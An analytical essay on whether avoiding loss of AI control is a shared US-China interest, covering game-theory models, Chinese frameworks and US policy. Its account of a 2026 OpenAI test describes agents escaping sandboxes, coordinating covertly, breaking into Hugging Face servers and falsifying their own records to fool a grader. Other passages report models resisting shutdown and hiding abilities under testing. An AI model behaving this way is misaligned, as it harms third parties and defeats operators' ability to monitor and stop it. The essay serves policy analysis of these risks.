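# Loss of control of AI as a shared interest of the United States and China

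## What does it mean to lose control of an AI system?

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI), and American politicians commonly describe them as being in a race. Many researchers and some officials argue that the two countries still share one interest, because neither would gain from building an AI system it could not control. If so, they might manage to jointly restrain their development of AI. The argument depends heavily on what "losing control" means, because people use the phrase for anything from a misbehaving program to the end of human rule.

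Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot correct it, stop it or shut it down. A chatbot that insults a customer acts against its operator's wishes, but the operator has not lost control because they can still switch it off. Oversight is the ability of people to see what an AI system is doing and to correct or stop it. People need to see what the system is doing first, because an operator who has not noticed a problem will not stop it, even with a good off switch.

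Misuse is a different danger, in which a person directs the system to do harm and it complies. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a statement by the American company behind ChatGPT on the safeguards for a powerful new model, describes protections against malicious users and, separately, protections against unauthorised actions by the model when no user intends harm.

An automated weapon becomes a case of loss of control only when it acts against its commanders' wishes and they cannot call it off. Firing without human approval is not enough, because its commanders may have built it to do that and may still be able to call it off. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating the decision to launch nuclear weapons. Such a system would be alarming even if it worked perfectly,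 because of the job its makers gave it.

### From a stopped agent to an unstoppable system

Loss of control comes in degrees. In the mildest cases, an AI agent (a model that works through a task by itself over many steps, running programs and using tools) exceeds its instructions and someone stops it. Strictly speaking, its operators have not lost control, but they have seen how they could. In worse cases, the agent may carry on for days because nobody has noticed, or its operators may notice but struggle to find every copy. In the most severe cases, nobody can stop the system, however much they know about it.

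Writers who worry about the most extreme loss of control usually have superintelligence in mind, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. (The Trump administration uses "super intelligence", or "SI", for AI in general.) In one path to superintelligence that Rendall and colleagues describe, AI systems take over more and more of AI research, each generation helps to build a better one, and progress speeds up until it outruns human understanding. A superintelligence might let the state that controlled it dominate all others, but if nobody controlled it, it might dominate everyone, including the state that built it.

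### The break-in at Hugging Face

A well-documented case near the mild end occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. It used a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. Each task gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent must use to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". The agents worked in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, with no permitted access to the internet or to one another. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports 198 tasks that none of the company's models had ever answered correctly. These made up 93% of the tasks that the agents later discussed among themselves.

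The agents' sandboxes shared a store of software packages, and on 8 July agents stuck on their tasks began using the names of its folders as a message board, leaving notes for one another. They reached the internet through flaws in the same store. On 10 July one agent found 14 login credentials for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, exposed in a public dataset, and posted them to the board. Between 11 and 13 July agents combined such credentials with previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems and broke in. OpenAI said in its technical report that agents had run their own commands on 41 Hugging Face production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

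METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced AI, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to investigate on OpenAI's premises for six days. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents used the main message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Some 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use.

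Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the flags without solving the tasks. In their written reasoning, however, they assumed that an automated grader would check how they had obtained each flag, and they broke into Hugging Face's systems largely to look for clues about that grader. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the break-in did not improve their scores. Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task but joined in anyway, though some refused. METR's researchers caution that the transcripts were so long that they had to leave much of the reading to AI models, which made mistakes.

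OpenAI learned of its agents' break-in at Hugging Face by investigating unusual activity in its own network, not by watching the agents. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. Only on 19 July did an alert inside OpenAI's network start the investigation that led back to its agents. By then, some of them had administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. On 20 July the two companies compared stolen credentials and found that they matched.

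Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs. An internal team had seen an agent using an earlier message board in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. OpenAI believes that the monitoring it now runs on the agents' reasoning, which was not running on these tests, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

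On 25 July, OpenAI ended all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it. It also slowed work on other models, partly because of the break-in and partly because Astra, its next major model, had shown signs of dangerous hacking ability. On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) a two-week halt to reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. (Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its results.) The largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, and on 1 September OpenAI was still holding back some smaller runs.

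A second pause followed within weeks. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that in September another research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI suspended training of its most capable models for 11 days. Training resumed on 1 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that the company has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, so the Hugging Face incident was not an isolated case.

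OpenAI called the July incident a "warning shot" and wrote that current capabilities "present the possibility of loss-of-control incidents". That seems about right if "possibility" is taken literally. Oversight failed in July, especially detection. The agents had been loose for eleven days when the alert came. Once OpenAI's staff understood what was happening, they shut down the test and the agents' access within about a day, though many agents' runs had already ended by then.

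Some of the details that sound most severe are also milder than they seem. Agents worked hard to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts METR examined contain faked entries. But wherever METR's researchers saw an agent's reasoning about this, the agent was trying to fool the automated grader, and they found no case of an agent doing it to deceive people. The agents were also running without the instructions and controls that OpenAI gives its public products. In later tests, ChatGPT's production set-up cut the tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

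The investigation METR agreed with OpenAI did not cover whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances, or how training had produced their behaviour. So the case does not show whether a more capable system would hide from its operators or survive their attempts to stop it. It does give some reason to doubt that stopping a system is as simple as the phrase "off switch" suggests. By 23 July, OpenAI had been told that everything running on that family of research models was shut down, but six days later it found another version still running.

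### How likely experts think the severe end is

Experts disagree widely about how likely a catastrophic loss of control is, and their estimates are rough. In the most frequently cited survey, Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers in 2023 who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent gave a 5% probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. When the question named people's inability to control AI systems as the cause, the median was 10%, even though a narrower event cannot be more probable than a broader one that includes it. Different respondents answered the two versions, but the result still suggests that small differences between such estimates mean little. The spread of answers is more informative, with between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, giving at least a 10% chance of outcomes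 as bad as extinction.

The disagreement is partly about timing. Rendall and colleagues cite the same survey's forecast of a 50% chance that AI will outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047, and note that many now expect this within a decade, while a few say it has already happened. There is also disagreement about how quickly AI could change things. Sceptics such as the political scientist James Fearon point out that even a brilliant idea has to go through procurement and production before it changes anything, which would give people more time to notice and correct a failure. None of these forecasters has a track record of predicting loss of control, because it has never happened.

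### Where the two countries stand

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and American companies build them. In January 2026 the research institute Epoch AI reported that every model to reach the frontier since 2023, as measured by its index of benchmark scores, had come from the United States. Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. The three-year average is a poor guide to the gap on any particular day. The comparison also covers only models that outsiders can test, and OpenAI had not released the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

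The American lead in compute (the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI systems) looks larger. In a dataset Epoch AI compiled up to March 2025, the United States had about 75% of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China about 15%. These shares are rough because the dataset covered perhaps only 10% to 20% of total performance and is now well over a year old.

Neither measure is as exact as a count of warheads. Rendall and colleagues stress that AI, unlike planes or missiles, is hard to count, and that assessments of what a system can do are often wrong. For loss of control, though, the exact size of the gap may matter less than the fact that it is measured in months. OpenAI expects many other developers' models, including open-source ones, to soon match the abilities shown in July. If so, a hazard that first appears in an American laboratory will appear in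 other countries before long.

### Why analysts picture a game of two players

Because so much frontier AI development happens in the United States and China, most analyses treat the problem as a game between the two governments. Each can keep advancing frontier capability (race) or stop advancing it while safety research continues (pause). OpenAI's pauses in 2026 were much narrower than this kind of pause because they were short, covered one company and let smaller training runs continue.

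Solving the models then means finding an equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither side gains by changing its own choice alone. In the usual example, everyone drives on the right and no driver gains by moving to the left, so driving on the right is an equilibrium. Driving on the left would be another. An equilibrium need not be good for anyone. Two countries could both be racing and both wish that neither were, yet neither would gain by pausing alone.

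This picture is simple enough to reason about, but it leaves out the companies. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI itself decided which training runs to stop and when to restart them. A government that wanted to pause would have to make its companies pause, and they compete with one another as well as with foreign rivals.

It leaves out other states and armed groups too. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, argue that research on AI and war has focused almost entirely on the great powers, and describe how smaller wars might make loss of control more likely. An army under pressure might deploy a system before anyone had made it safe. A state worn down by a long conflict might give an AI system work that its own officials could no longer do, and the confusion of war might hide early signs of failure. Kempkey and colleagues call these routes speculative and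 decline to quantify them. All of them require smaller powers to obtain highly capable systems, perhaps through open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run. A pause by the United States and China would slow the arrival of new systems like these but would not affect those already in circulation.

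## Why would both countries want to avoid it?

An AI system capable enough to escape its operators permanently would probably not stay in one country. Rendall and colleagues expect that a superintelligence could copy itself across the internet, as computer viruses do now, or persuade people to leave it running. They also cite a scenario in which it sends its own code, with engineering instructions, to foreign governments that have little to lose. The harm would then fall on both the country that built the system and its rival. The builder would also lose the advantage it had raced for, because a system its operators cannot control gives them no power over anyone else. Each government therefore has a reason to want both itself and its rival to keep control of their AI systems.

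Rendall and colleagues argue that no state has an interest in a rival losing control of a superintelligence. In an ordinary arms race, by contrast, a rival's failure is good news, since a missile that explodes on the launch pad leaves nobody else worse off. They conclude that even a selfish government should give away what it learns about keeping superintelligent systems under control. The United States set a precedent during the Cold War when it shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

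### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that superintelligence "will give a decisive economic and military advantage" and that "the free world's very survival will be at stake" in the race to build it. Later that year, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission advised Congress to set up a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches the most competent people at all intellectual work.

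*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lays out the case for racing before arguing against it. Advocates of racing assume that very powerful AI is feasible soon, and that whoever controls it while rivals do not will gain a decisive strategic advantage, enough to dominate everyone else. They also assume that a country's security depends on who gets that advantage, and that some rival is racing for it or soon will. Many add that well-behaved AGI would cure diseases and speed up economic growth, so each year of delay would do harm.

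Official language in Washington has since moved towards the advocates, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title. Policy has moved less. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues found neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and noted that the United States had repeatedly loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China. A government that believed its survival depended on winning would be unlikely to do that. Still, RAND, an American policy research organisation, modelled the benefits of being first against dangers that include uncontrolled AGI, and its results suggest that incentives will continue to favour acceleration.

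The political scientist Sarah Kreps makes a different case for speed in a collection of essays, Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. She argues that the most dangerous time is the period before AGI arrives, when neither side knows what the other has and each may miscalculate. She would shorten that period by developing AI quickly and openly. The failures she considers are mostly false outputs and officials who trust them too much, so she barely addresses systems that resist correction. Her proposal also depends on openness, which a race would discourage.

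### The advocates' premise turned against them

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept, for the sake of argument, the advocates' premise that superintelligence would let its owner overpower a great power's military, including its nuclear deterrent. But a system able to do that could also overpower the military of the state that built it. If that state lost control of the system, it would be as vulnerable to the system as it had feared being to its rival. The system might not turn against the state, but the state would have no way to ensure that it didn't.

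Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control is, but they argue that the advocates' premise makes it more likely. A slow and visible lead would probably not end in military dominance, because rivals would notice and could steal the work, attack it or catch up as the technology spread. Dominance would therefore require a sudden jump in ability, perhaps because AI systems had begun to improve AI systems. After such a jump, methods that controlled the previous system might fail on the new one, and there would be little time to find others. This argument is less secure than the one about severity, which follows almost directly from what the advocates already believe, because it depends on a forecast of how dominance would come about.

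### A 10% risk against a 20% risk

A government may want to avoid an outcome and still risk it. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States is about to build superintelligence and believes that doing so carries a 10% chance of a loss of control that threatens human survival. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence and either lose control or gain a decisive military advantage. The example counts those two results as equally bad, so the United States builds superintelligence because doing so halves the chance of the worst outcome.

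In the example, the United States builds even though it does not want a race. It would prefer that neither country build, because the risk would then be zero instead of 10%. The two countries still share an interest in avoiding loss of control, but that interest is not enough to stop the United States from building while it thinks China might go ahead.

The table shows how the choice changes with the assumptions. It counts extinction as 100 units of harm and multiplies each harm by its probability. The first row is from Katzke and Futerman, and the other figures are illustrations.

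| Assumptions | Expected harm if the US builds | Expected harm if the US holds back | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example: defeat counts as 100 | 10 | 20 | Build |
| Chance that China builds falls to 5% | 10 | 5 | Hold back |
| Defeat counts as 30, and China would lose control in a tenth of cases | 10 | 7.4 | Hold back |
| Defeat counts as 30, and China would lose control in half of cases | 10 | 13 | Build |
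| Haste raises the US risk of losing control to 25% | 25 | 20 | Hold back |

Washington's estimate of what China will do matters most. If defeat is considered as bad as extinction, building AI is the better choice only while the chance that China builds it is above 10%. Evidence that lowered Washington's estimate below 10% would reverse the decision, even if AI were no safer.

Katzke and Futerman's example also assumes that defeat is as bad as extinction. They do not say how the 20% divides between a Chinese loss of control and Chinese dominance, and under this assumption the split makes no difference. It matters if defeat is less bad than extinction. If China would be as careful as the United States, the 20% splits into a 2% chance of extinction and an 18% chance of defeat. Building carries a 10% chance of extinction, so the United States should then hold back if it thinks defeat is less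 than about 44% as bad as extinction. But if China would lose control half the time, holding back also carries a 10% chance of extinction, plus a 10% chance of defeat, so any dislike of defeat makes building the better choice. A government that believes its rival is reckless can therefore be justified in racing even if it does not much fear being dominated.

It is hard to know how leaders would weigh losing control of AI against losing to a rival. Katzke and Futerman recall the physicist Arthur Compton, who considered the possibility that the first atomic test would destroy the atmosphere and said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind. Rendall and colleagues quote a gloomier view from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who warn that reasoning similar to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" could lead officials to tolerate a double-digit risk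 of losing control.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, also count defeat as equal to catastrophe in their model. They admit that this is probably unrealistic, since states would likely prefer conquest by humans to destruction by AI. Treating defeat as less bad than catastrophe makes racing more tempting in their model, because a state that races can still be defeated. It has the opposite effect in Katzke and Futerman's example, where only a state that holds back can be defeated. In reality, a state could be defeated whether it races or holds back, so the effect of the correction depends on which choice makes defeat more likely.

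The example also leaves out the risk of war. Katzke and Futerman argue separately that China might attack American data centres rather than let such a project finish. If building had more than about an 11% chance of provoking a war as bad as extinction, the United States would do better to hold back.

More awkwardly, the example assigns no value to winning. Aarne and Petrie suppose that winning might be worth up to 1.5 times as much as a stable agreement, on a scale where catastrophe is worth nothing. At that upper value, a state certain to win would do better to build whenever the chance of catastrophe was below one in three, because two-thirds of 1.5 is 1. This would be true even if its rival did not intend to build. The shared interest therefore depends on governments racing mainly out of fear, as Katzke and Futerman assume. Advocates of racing usually, but not always, give fear as their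 motive. Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, wrote in 2024 that democracies should "use AI to achieve robust military superiority", which Beijing could hardly see as purely defensive.

### If the risk is small, or only the rival is careless

Many people would put the risk of losing control far below 10%. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon says he has no considered view on AI systems that act on their own. He also asks how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that "by hypothesis, we cannot currently conceive of". Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat that is hard to conceive of is not necessarily improbable, and give the example of viruses before modern medicine. That is true, but it does not show that the threat is probable.

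Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that the danger remains even if the first AGI turns out to be safe, because a later, more powerful system could still escape control. Rushing also raises the risk of other catastrophes, including preventive war and gradually handing decisions over to machines, so a government that dismissed loss of control would still have reasons to slow down. Even so, Aarne and Petrie observe that a serious effort to coordinate would be unlikely to start if the danger seemed very low.

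A government might also believe that the danger is real only in its rival's hands. It would then want its rival to stop but see no need to do the same. Aschenbrenner argued along these lines that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", because the leader could "cash in" part of its lead to do extra safety work at the critical moment. Rendall and colleagues object that this assumes a government that would want to spend its lead on safety. They see little sign of one in an administration that seeks "global AI dominance" and that dismissed most federal employees working on AI, including on its safety, during a cost-cutting drive in early 2025. Aschenbrenner also assumed that China would not start a war to stop the US project, and that Washington could then impose its safety rules on Beijing or disarm it without unacceptable harm.

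The events of 2026 are a modest test of the idea. OpenAI paused twice, giving up some time for safety, but only after its agents had broken out.

Racing also makes it harder to be careful. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next replaces it. Advocates of racing can answer that safety researchers need advanced systems to study, and may soon use them to do the research, so slowing AI down slows safety work too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this may be true, but researchers still have half as long at every level of capability, and competition draws people and computers towards making systems more powerful.

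Miles Brundage, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, saw signs of this in 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each had a policy stating that it might relax its safeguards if competitors did. Outside testers got days or weeks with new models, while two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months. Brundage acknowledges that better testing procedures explain some of the change.

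### Who would gain, and who would be hurt

People within a country can have different interests, which the argument so far has ignored. Katzke and Futerman note that a superintelligence strong enough to dominate foreign states would give the few people who controlled it the same advantage over their fellow citizens, and would make a successful coup far more likely. They present this as a reason for a democracy not to race, but it could lead someone who expected to be among those few people to race harder.

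Companies also have their own reasons to promote the idea of a race with China. Rendall and colleagues write that much of the lobbying for it comes from the technology industry, and they compare this to past cases in which groups with inside information and a stake in rivalry exaggerated foreign threats.

The two countries share an interest in avoiding loss of control, but the people making the decisions may not act on it. Extinction would kill presidents and shareholders along with everyone else. Even so, someone who would receive a large share of the gains and only one person's share of the harm may accept a risk that the country as a whole would refuse.

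A failure might also stay local. The break-in at Hugging Face hurt particular companies, and OpenAI's staff could still shut the agents down. A rival government has little to fear from a failure like that and might even welcome it. Rendall and colleagues are writing about superintelligence when they say that no state has an interest in its rivals losing control. The shared interest is therefore strongest for systems that do not yet exist and weaker for those that exist when governments decide whether to race.

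AI can cause harm across borders well before it reaches superintelligence. Fearon expects AI to make biological and chemical weapons easier for terrorists to obtain, and thinks the United States and China could have a common interest in preventing this. That is misuse rather than loss of control, but an uncontrolled system with the same abilities would be no easier to confine to one country.

### Would winning bring dominance?

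Fearon's main argument is that even a superintelligence would struggle to disarm a well-prepared nuclear power. An attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at almost the same moment. The attack would involve thousands of uncertain steps, and nobody could rehearse it. The defender could add decoys, cut its command systems off from outside networks, or hide nuclear weapons inside the attacker's territory in advance. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon concludes that a decisive advantage is too unlikely to justify an intensive arms race.

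Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that anyone could get far enough ahead in AI to dominate their rivals. If AI improved through numbered levels, a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but might not be able to dominate one at level 29. Keeping a large gap would be difficult because rivals can steal models. AI companies generally stand at two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five means being able to keep out the best-resourced states. A rival that was falling behind could also sabotage data centres or fire missiles at them.

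None of this is conclusive. If AI systems began to improve themselves rapidly, a small lead could become a large one before anyone had time to steal or sabotage the technology. But a country gains a decisive advantage only if it stays in control of its AI, and control is most likely to fail during very rapid improvement.

If these doubts are right, they weaken the main reason to race. They also weaken Katzke and Futerman's argument, because a system that could not defeat a great power's military would not threaten its builder in the way they describe. Such a system might still be very dangerous. Fearon's reasoning is about one state attacking another, and nuclear weapons deter states because states have cities to lose. An uncontrolled system with copies on computers in many countries, including the builder's own, would have no cities to lose and could be nearly impossible to get rid of.

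The two countries would still compete even if winning the AI race gave neither a decisive advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that AI would still bring large benefits, although losing would be much less frightening because the losers could catch up. Karl Mueller, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe AI can do, whether or not they are right. A government that wrongly expected its rival to gain a decisive advantage would have as strong a motive to race as one that expected it correctly.

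## What does each government believe, and what does it think the other believes?

A government that fears losing control of AI may still race if it thinks its rival does not share the fear. Judging how likely that is requires knowing what people in Beijing and Washington believe, and the evidence is uneven. Officials talk about AI constantly, but they risk little by doing so. Rules are better evidence because they impose delays and expenses on a country's own developers. Spending would be stronger evidence still if it could be tied to superintelligence, but spending on AI in general does not show whether anyone is trying to build it.

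### Chinese official language on loss of control

The fullest Chinese statements about loss of control are in the AI Safety Governance Framework, a series of documents. TC260, a committee that writes many of China's technical standards for AI, drafts them under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's most powerful internet regulator. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), TC260 wrote in the first version, in September 2024, that it could not rule out that future AI would obtain resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. In version 2.0, a year later, it added that a sudden leap in intelligence might come first, and it made "preventing loss of control" part of a governing principle.

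Sheehan and Singer (2025) examined version 2.0 of the framework in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. They found that human control comes first in its list of principles for trustworthy AI. For extreme situations, the drafters recommended circuit breakers and "one-click control", which are forms of off switch. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory wrote in a commentary on the regulator's website that the framework was meant to protect, among other things, the long-term survival of humanity (China Daily, 2025).

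TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, published on 14 September 2026, says in its preface that AI already shows signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems make themselves better, and that people should watch whether this outruns human foresight and control. It also describes reports of models that refused to shut down and rewrote or disabled the scripts meant to stop them. Such behavior could undermine the previous year's one-click controls. Other models reportedly hid their abilities when they noticed a test, or broke out of a test environment into real systems to raise their scores. That last description fits the break-in at Hugging Face, though the passage doesn't name a company.

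In 2024, the drafters treated loss of control as something future AI might cause. By 2026, they were listing deceiving testers and refusing instructions among models' current defects, alongside made-up answers.

In July 2026 China's leader, Xi Jinping, told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control", and nearly the same phrase appears in version 3.0. It was Xi's first time at the conference, according to *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a research group based in Beijing and Singapore.

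"Control" can mean more than one thing in Chinese policy. Sheehan and Singer point out that an AI system outside human control would also be outside the Communist Party's control, and that censorship of politically sensitive content has been the main force behind China's binding AI rules so far. A Chinese official who asks for "controllable" AI may mean chatbots that avoid forbidden subjects.

### The Foreign Ministry's two replies

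On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling on AI companies to slow the advance of their models. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI said they agreed. Asked about this two days later, the Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to Xinhua's English-language report, *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026).

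The Chinese original is less clear. *【ＡＩ】中國外交部：散播人工智能威脅敘事不符合任何一方利益* (2026), from the Hong Kong financial news service etnet, reports that Guo objected to people who spread "threat narratives" of various kinds. Amodei had claimed both that AI is a threat and that China is one, and Guo could have meant either claim. etnet's headline writer took him to mean the first.

The next day a reporter asked how China assessed the risks of AI. Guo said it was important to "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control", according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026). He also said that no country or company could find effective solutions alone. He did not say in either reply, as Xinhua reported them, whether China would accept a slowdown, so the replies are poor evidence that Beijing rejects the idea and no evidence that it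 would agree to one.

### What China asks of its developers

The frameworks are not law. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, told China's state broadcaster that version 3.0 is guidance, but that regulators can measure companies against it (央视新闻, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026).

Sheehan and Singer liken the framework to voluntary guidance from an American standards agency, but they expect China to turn its version into binding standards much faster. TC260 had a draft plan for the necessary standards within four months of the first framework. But the rules that have taken effect since then include standards for labelling AI-generated content, a subject the party already cared about, so they are weak evidence of how fast China would act on loss of control.

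China's rules for AI agents are a better test. In May 2026 the CAC and two other government bodies issued a policy that lists "operational loss of control" as a risk. They called on developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by their agents, and to leave final decisions to users. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a fuller version of the same Reuters story, adds that China has begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, said it would be the first in the world. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior official at the CAC, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that escape their sandboxes and attack real systems.

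Chinese developers have this problem too. In August, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around a sandbox that the UK's AI Security Institute was using to test it.

Most of the detailed work still concerns smaller failures. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a Chinese standards report on agents that deals mainly with leaked data, unauthorised use of tools and faults that spread from one system to another. The standards report also includes limits on autonomy and ways for people to intervene, which would help with loss of control too.

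Planning for emergencies is at a similar stage. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) argues that China already has a foundation to build on, because a single national framework has governed its disaster response since the early 2000s. The possible AI catastrophes the paper considers include a system that evades its creators, gathers resources and copies itself. But a Chinese standards body's guidelines for AI emergencies mention frontier AI risks only briefly, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. The same issue covers China's revised Cybersecurity Law, which has a new clause on AI but imposes no new legal duties.

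Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated Chinese think tank accepts that people could lose control of AGI, but ranks this as a medium-to-low priority because it thinks this is unlikely to happen soon. This ranking fits China's rules better than the most dramatic passages in the frameworks do. Chinese regulators seem to take loss of control seriously enough to plan for it, without yet making developers give up much because of it.

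### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Rendall and colleagues judge that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". Chinese leaders publicly call mostly for AI to be put to use. Sheehan and Singer describe a national plan called AI+, which is meant to upgrade the economy, society and government at a time of falling prices and an ageing population. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) dates the new emphasis on AI as a source of growth to January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. Chinese companies also release many of their models for anyone to download, which a state that expected to dominate the world with a secret lead would have reason to stop.

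Other evidence points towards a race, or at least towards keeping up. The Carnegie Endowment also reports heavy investment and a drive for self-sufficiency in every part of the technology, from chips to models. Version 3.0 of the framework gives development and security equal weight but, in the same sentence, calls innovation and development the "first priority". Sheehan and Singer concluded in 2025 that China weighs development more heavily than risk in both practice and rhetoric.

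It is hard to tell whether China is choosing not to pursue superintelligence or is unable to. China has much less compute than the United States, so even if its government badly wanted superintelligence, it might have to put its chips to other uses first. The push for widespread use of AI would also pay for better models later. A secret project would leave few public traces if the secrecy held. On balance the evidence supports Rendall and colleagues, but the "yet" in their sentence matters, because nearly all of the evidence is about what China has not been seen to do.

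### The United States: winning, with some exceptions

American official language is more openly competitive. On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei's essay, President Donald Trump played down calls for his administration to slow AI development, saying that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to Business Standard's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) describes his 2025 AI Action Plan as a strategy to speed up the building of AI infrastructure at home and achieve technological supremacy.

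The Trump administration has made few rules for AI, and its September 2026 accord with AI companies is voluntary. Trump wrote that month that he wanted to leave "super intelligence", meaning AI in general, "exactly where it is", and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). He told the United Nations that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

But he also said in his 13 September remarks that the country could set up guardrails, though he complained that negative forces were exaggerating the problem, according to etnet. Roytburg (2026) reports in Fortune's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was at the same time proposing that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security. She sees a gap between the administration's public stance and its private diplomacy.

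None of this shows why Trump prefers to press on. He may think loss of control is very unlikely, or that it is possible but less bad than a Chinese lead, or he may have given it little thought. Rendall and colleagues expect that policymakers with no experience of superintelligence will tend to dismiss it as science fiction. His reason matters because a serious accident might change the mind of someone who thought loss of control unlikely, but have less effect on someone who feared a Chinese lead more.

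The United States has few federal rules on AI, so American restraint depends largely on companies' own promises, which have become weaker. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached agreed danger thresholds. No company scored above C- for its preparations against existential threats.

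### Who promotes the race story

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how the technology industry has campaigned for a race with China through newspaper advertisements, industry white papers and congressional hearings. The article draws on research by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, including Transformer's own editor. It quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who wrote in an essay against safety regulation that the greatest risk of AI was that China would win "global dominance". AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the race a critical asset for American AI firms because it brings them their government's patronage.

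A belief can still be true if companies profit from it, and officials may hold it for other reasons. Trump and many members of both parties had their own reasons to worry about China. Companies also disagree with one another. In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, was still calling for steps to "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". A month later, three of his competitors endorsed a slower pace. The research is more useful as a warning about sources, since much of what Washington hears about Chinese intentions comes from people with products to sell.

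### What Americans expect China to do

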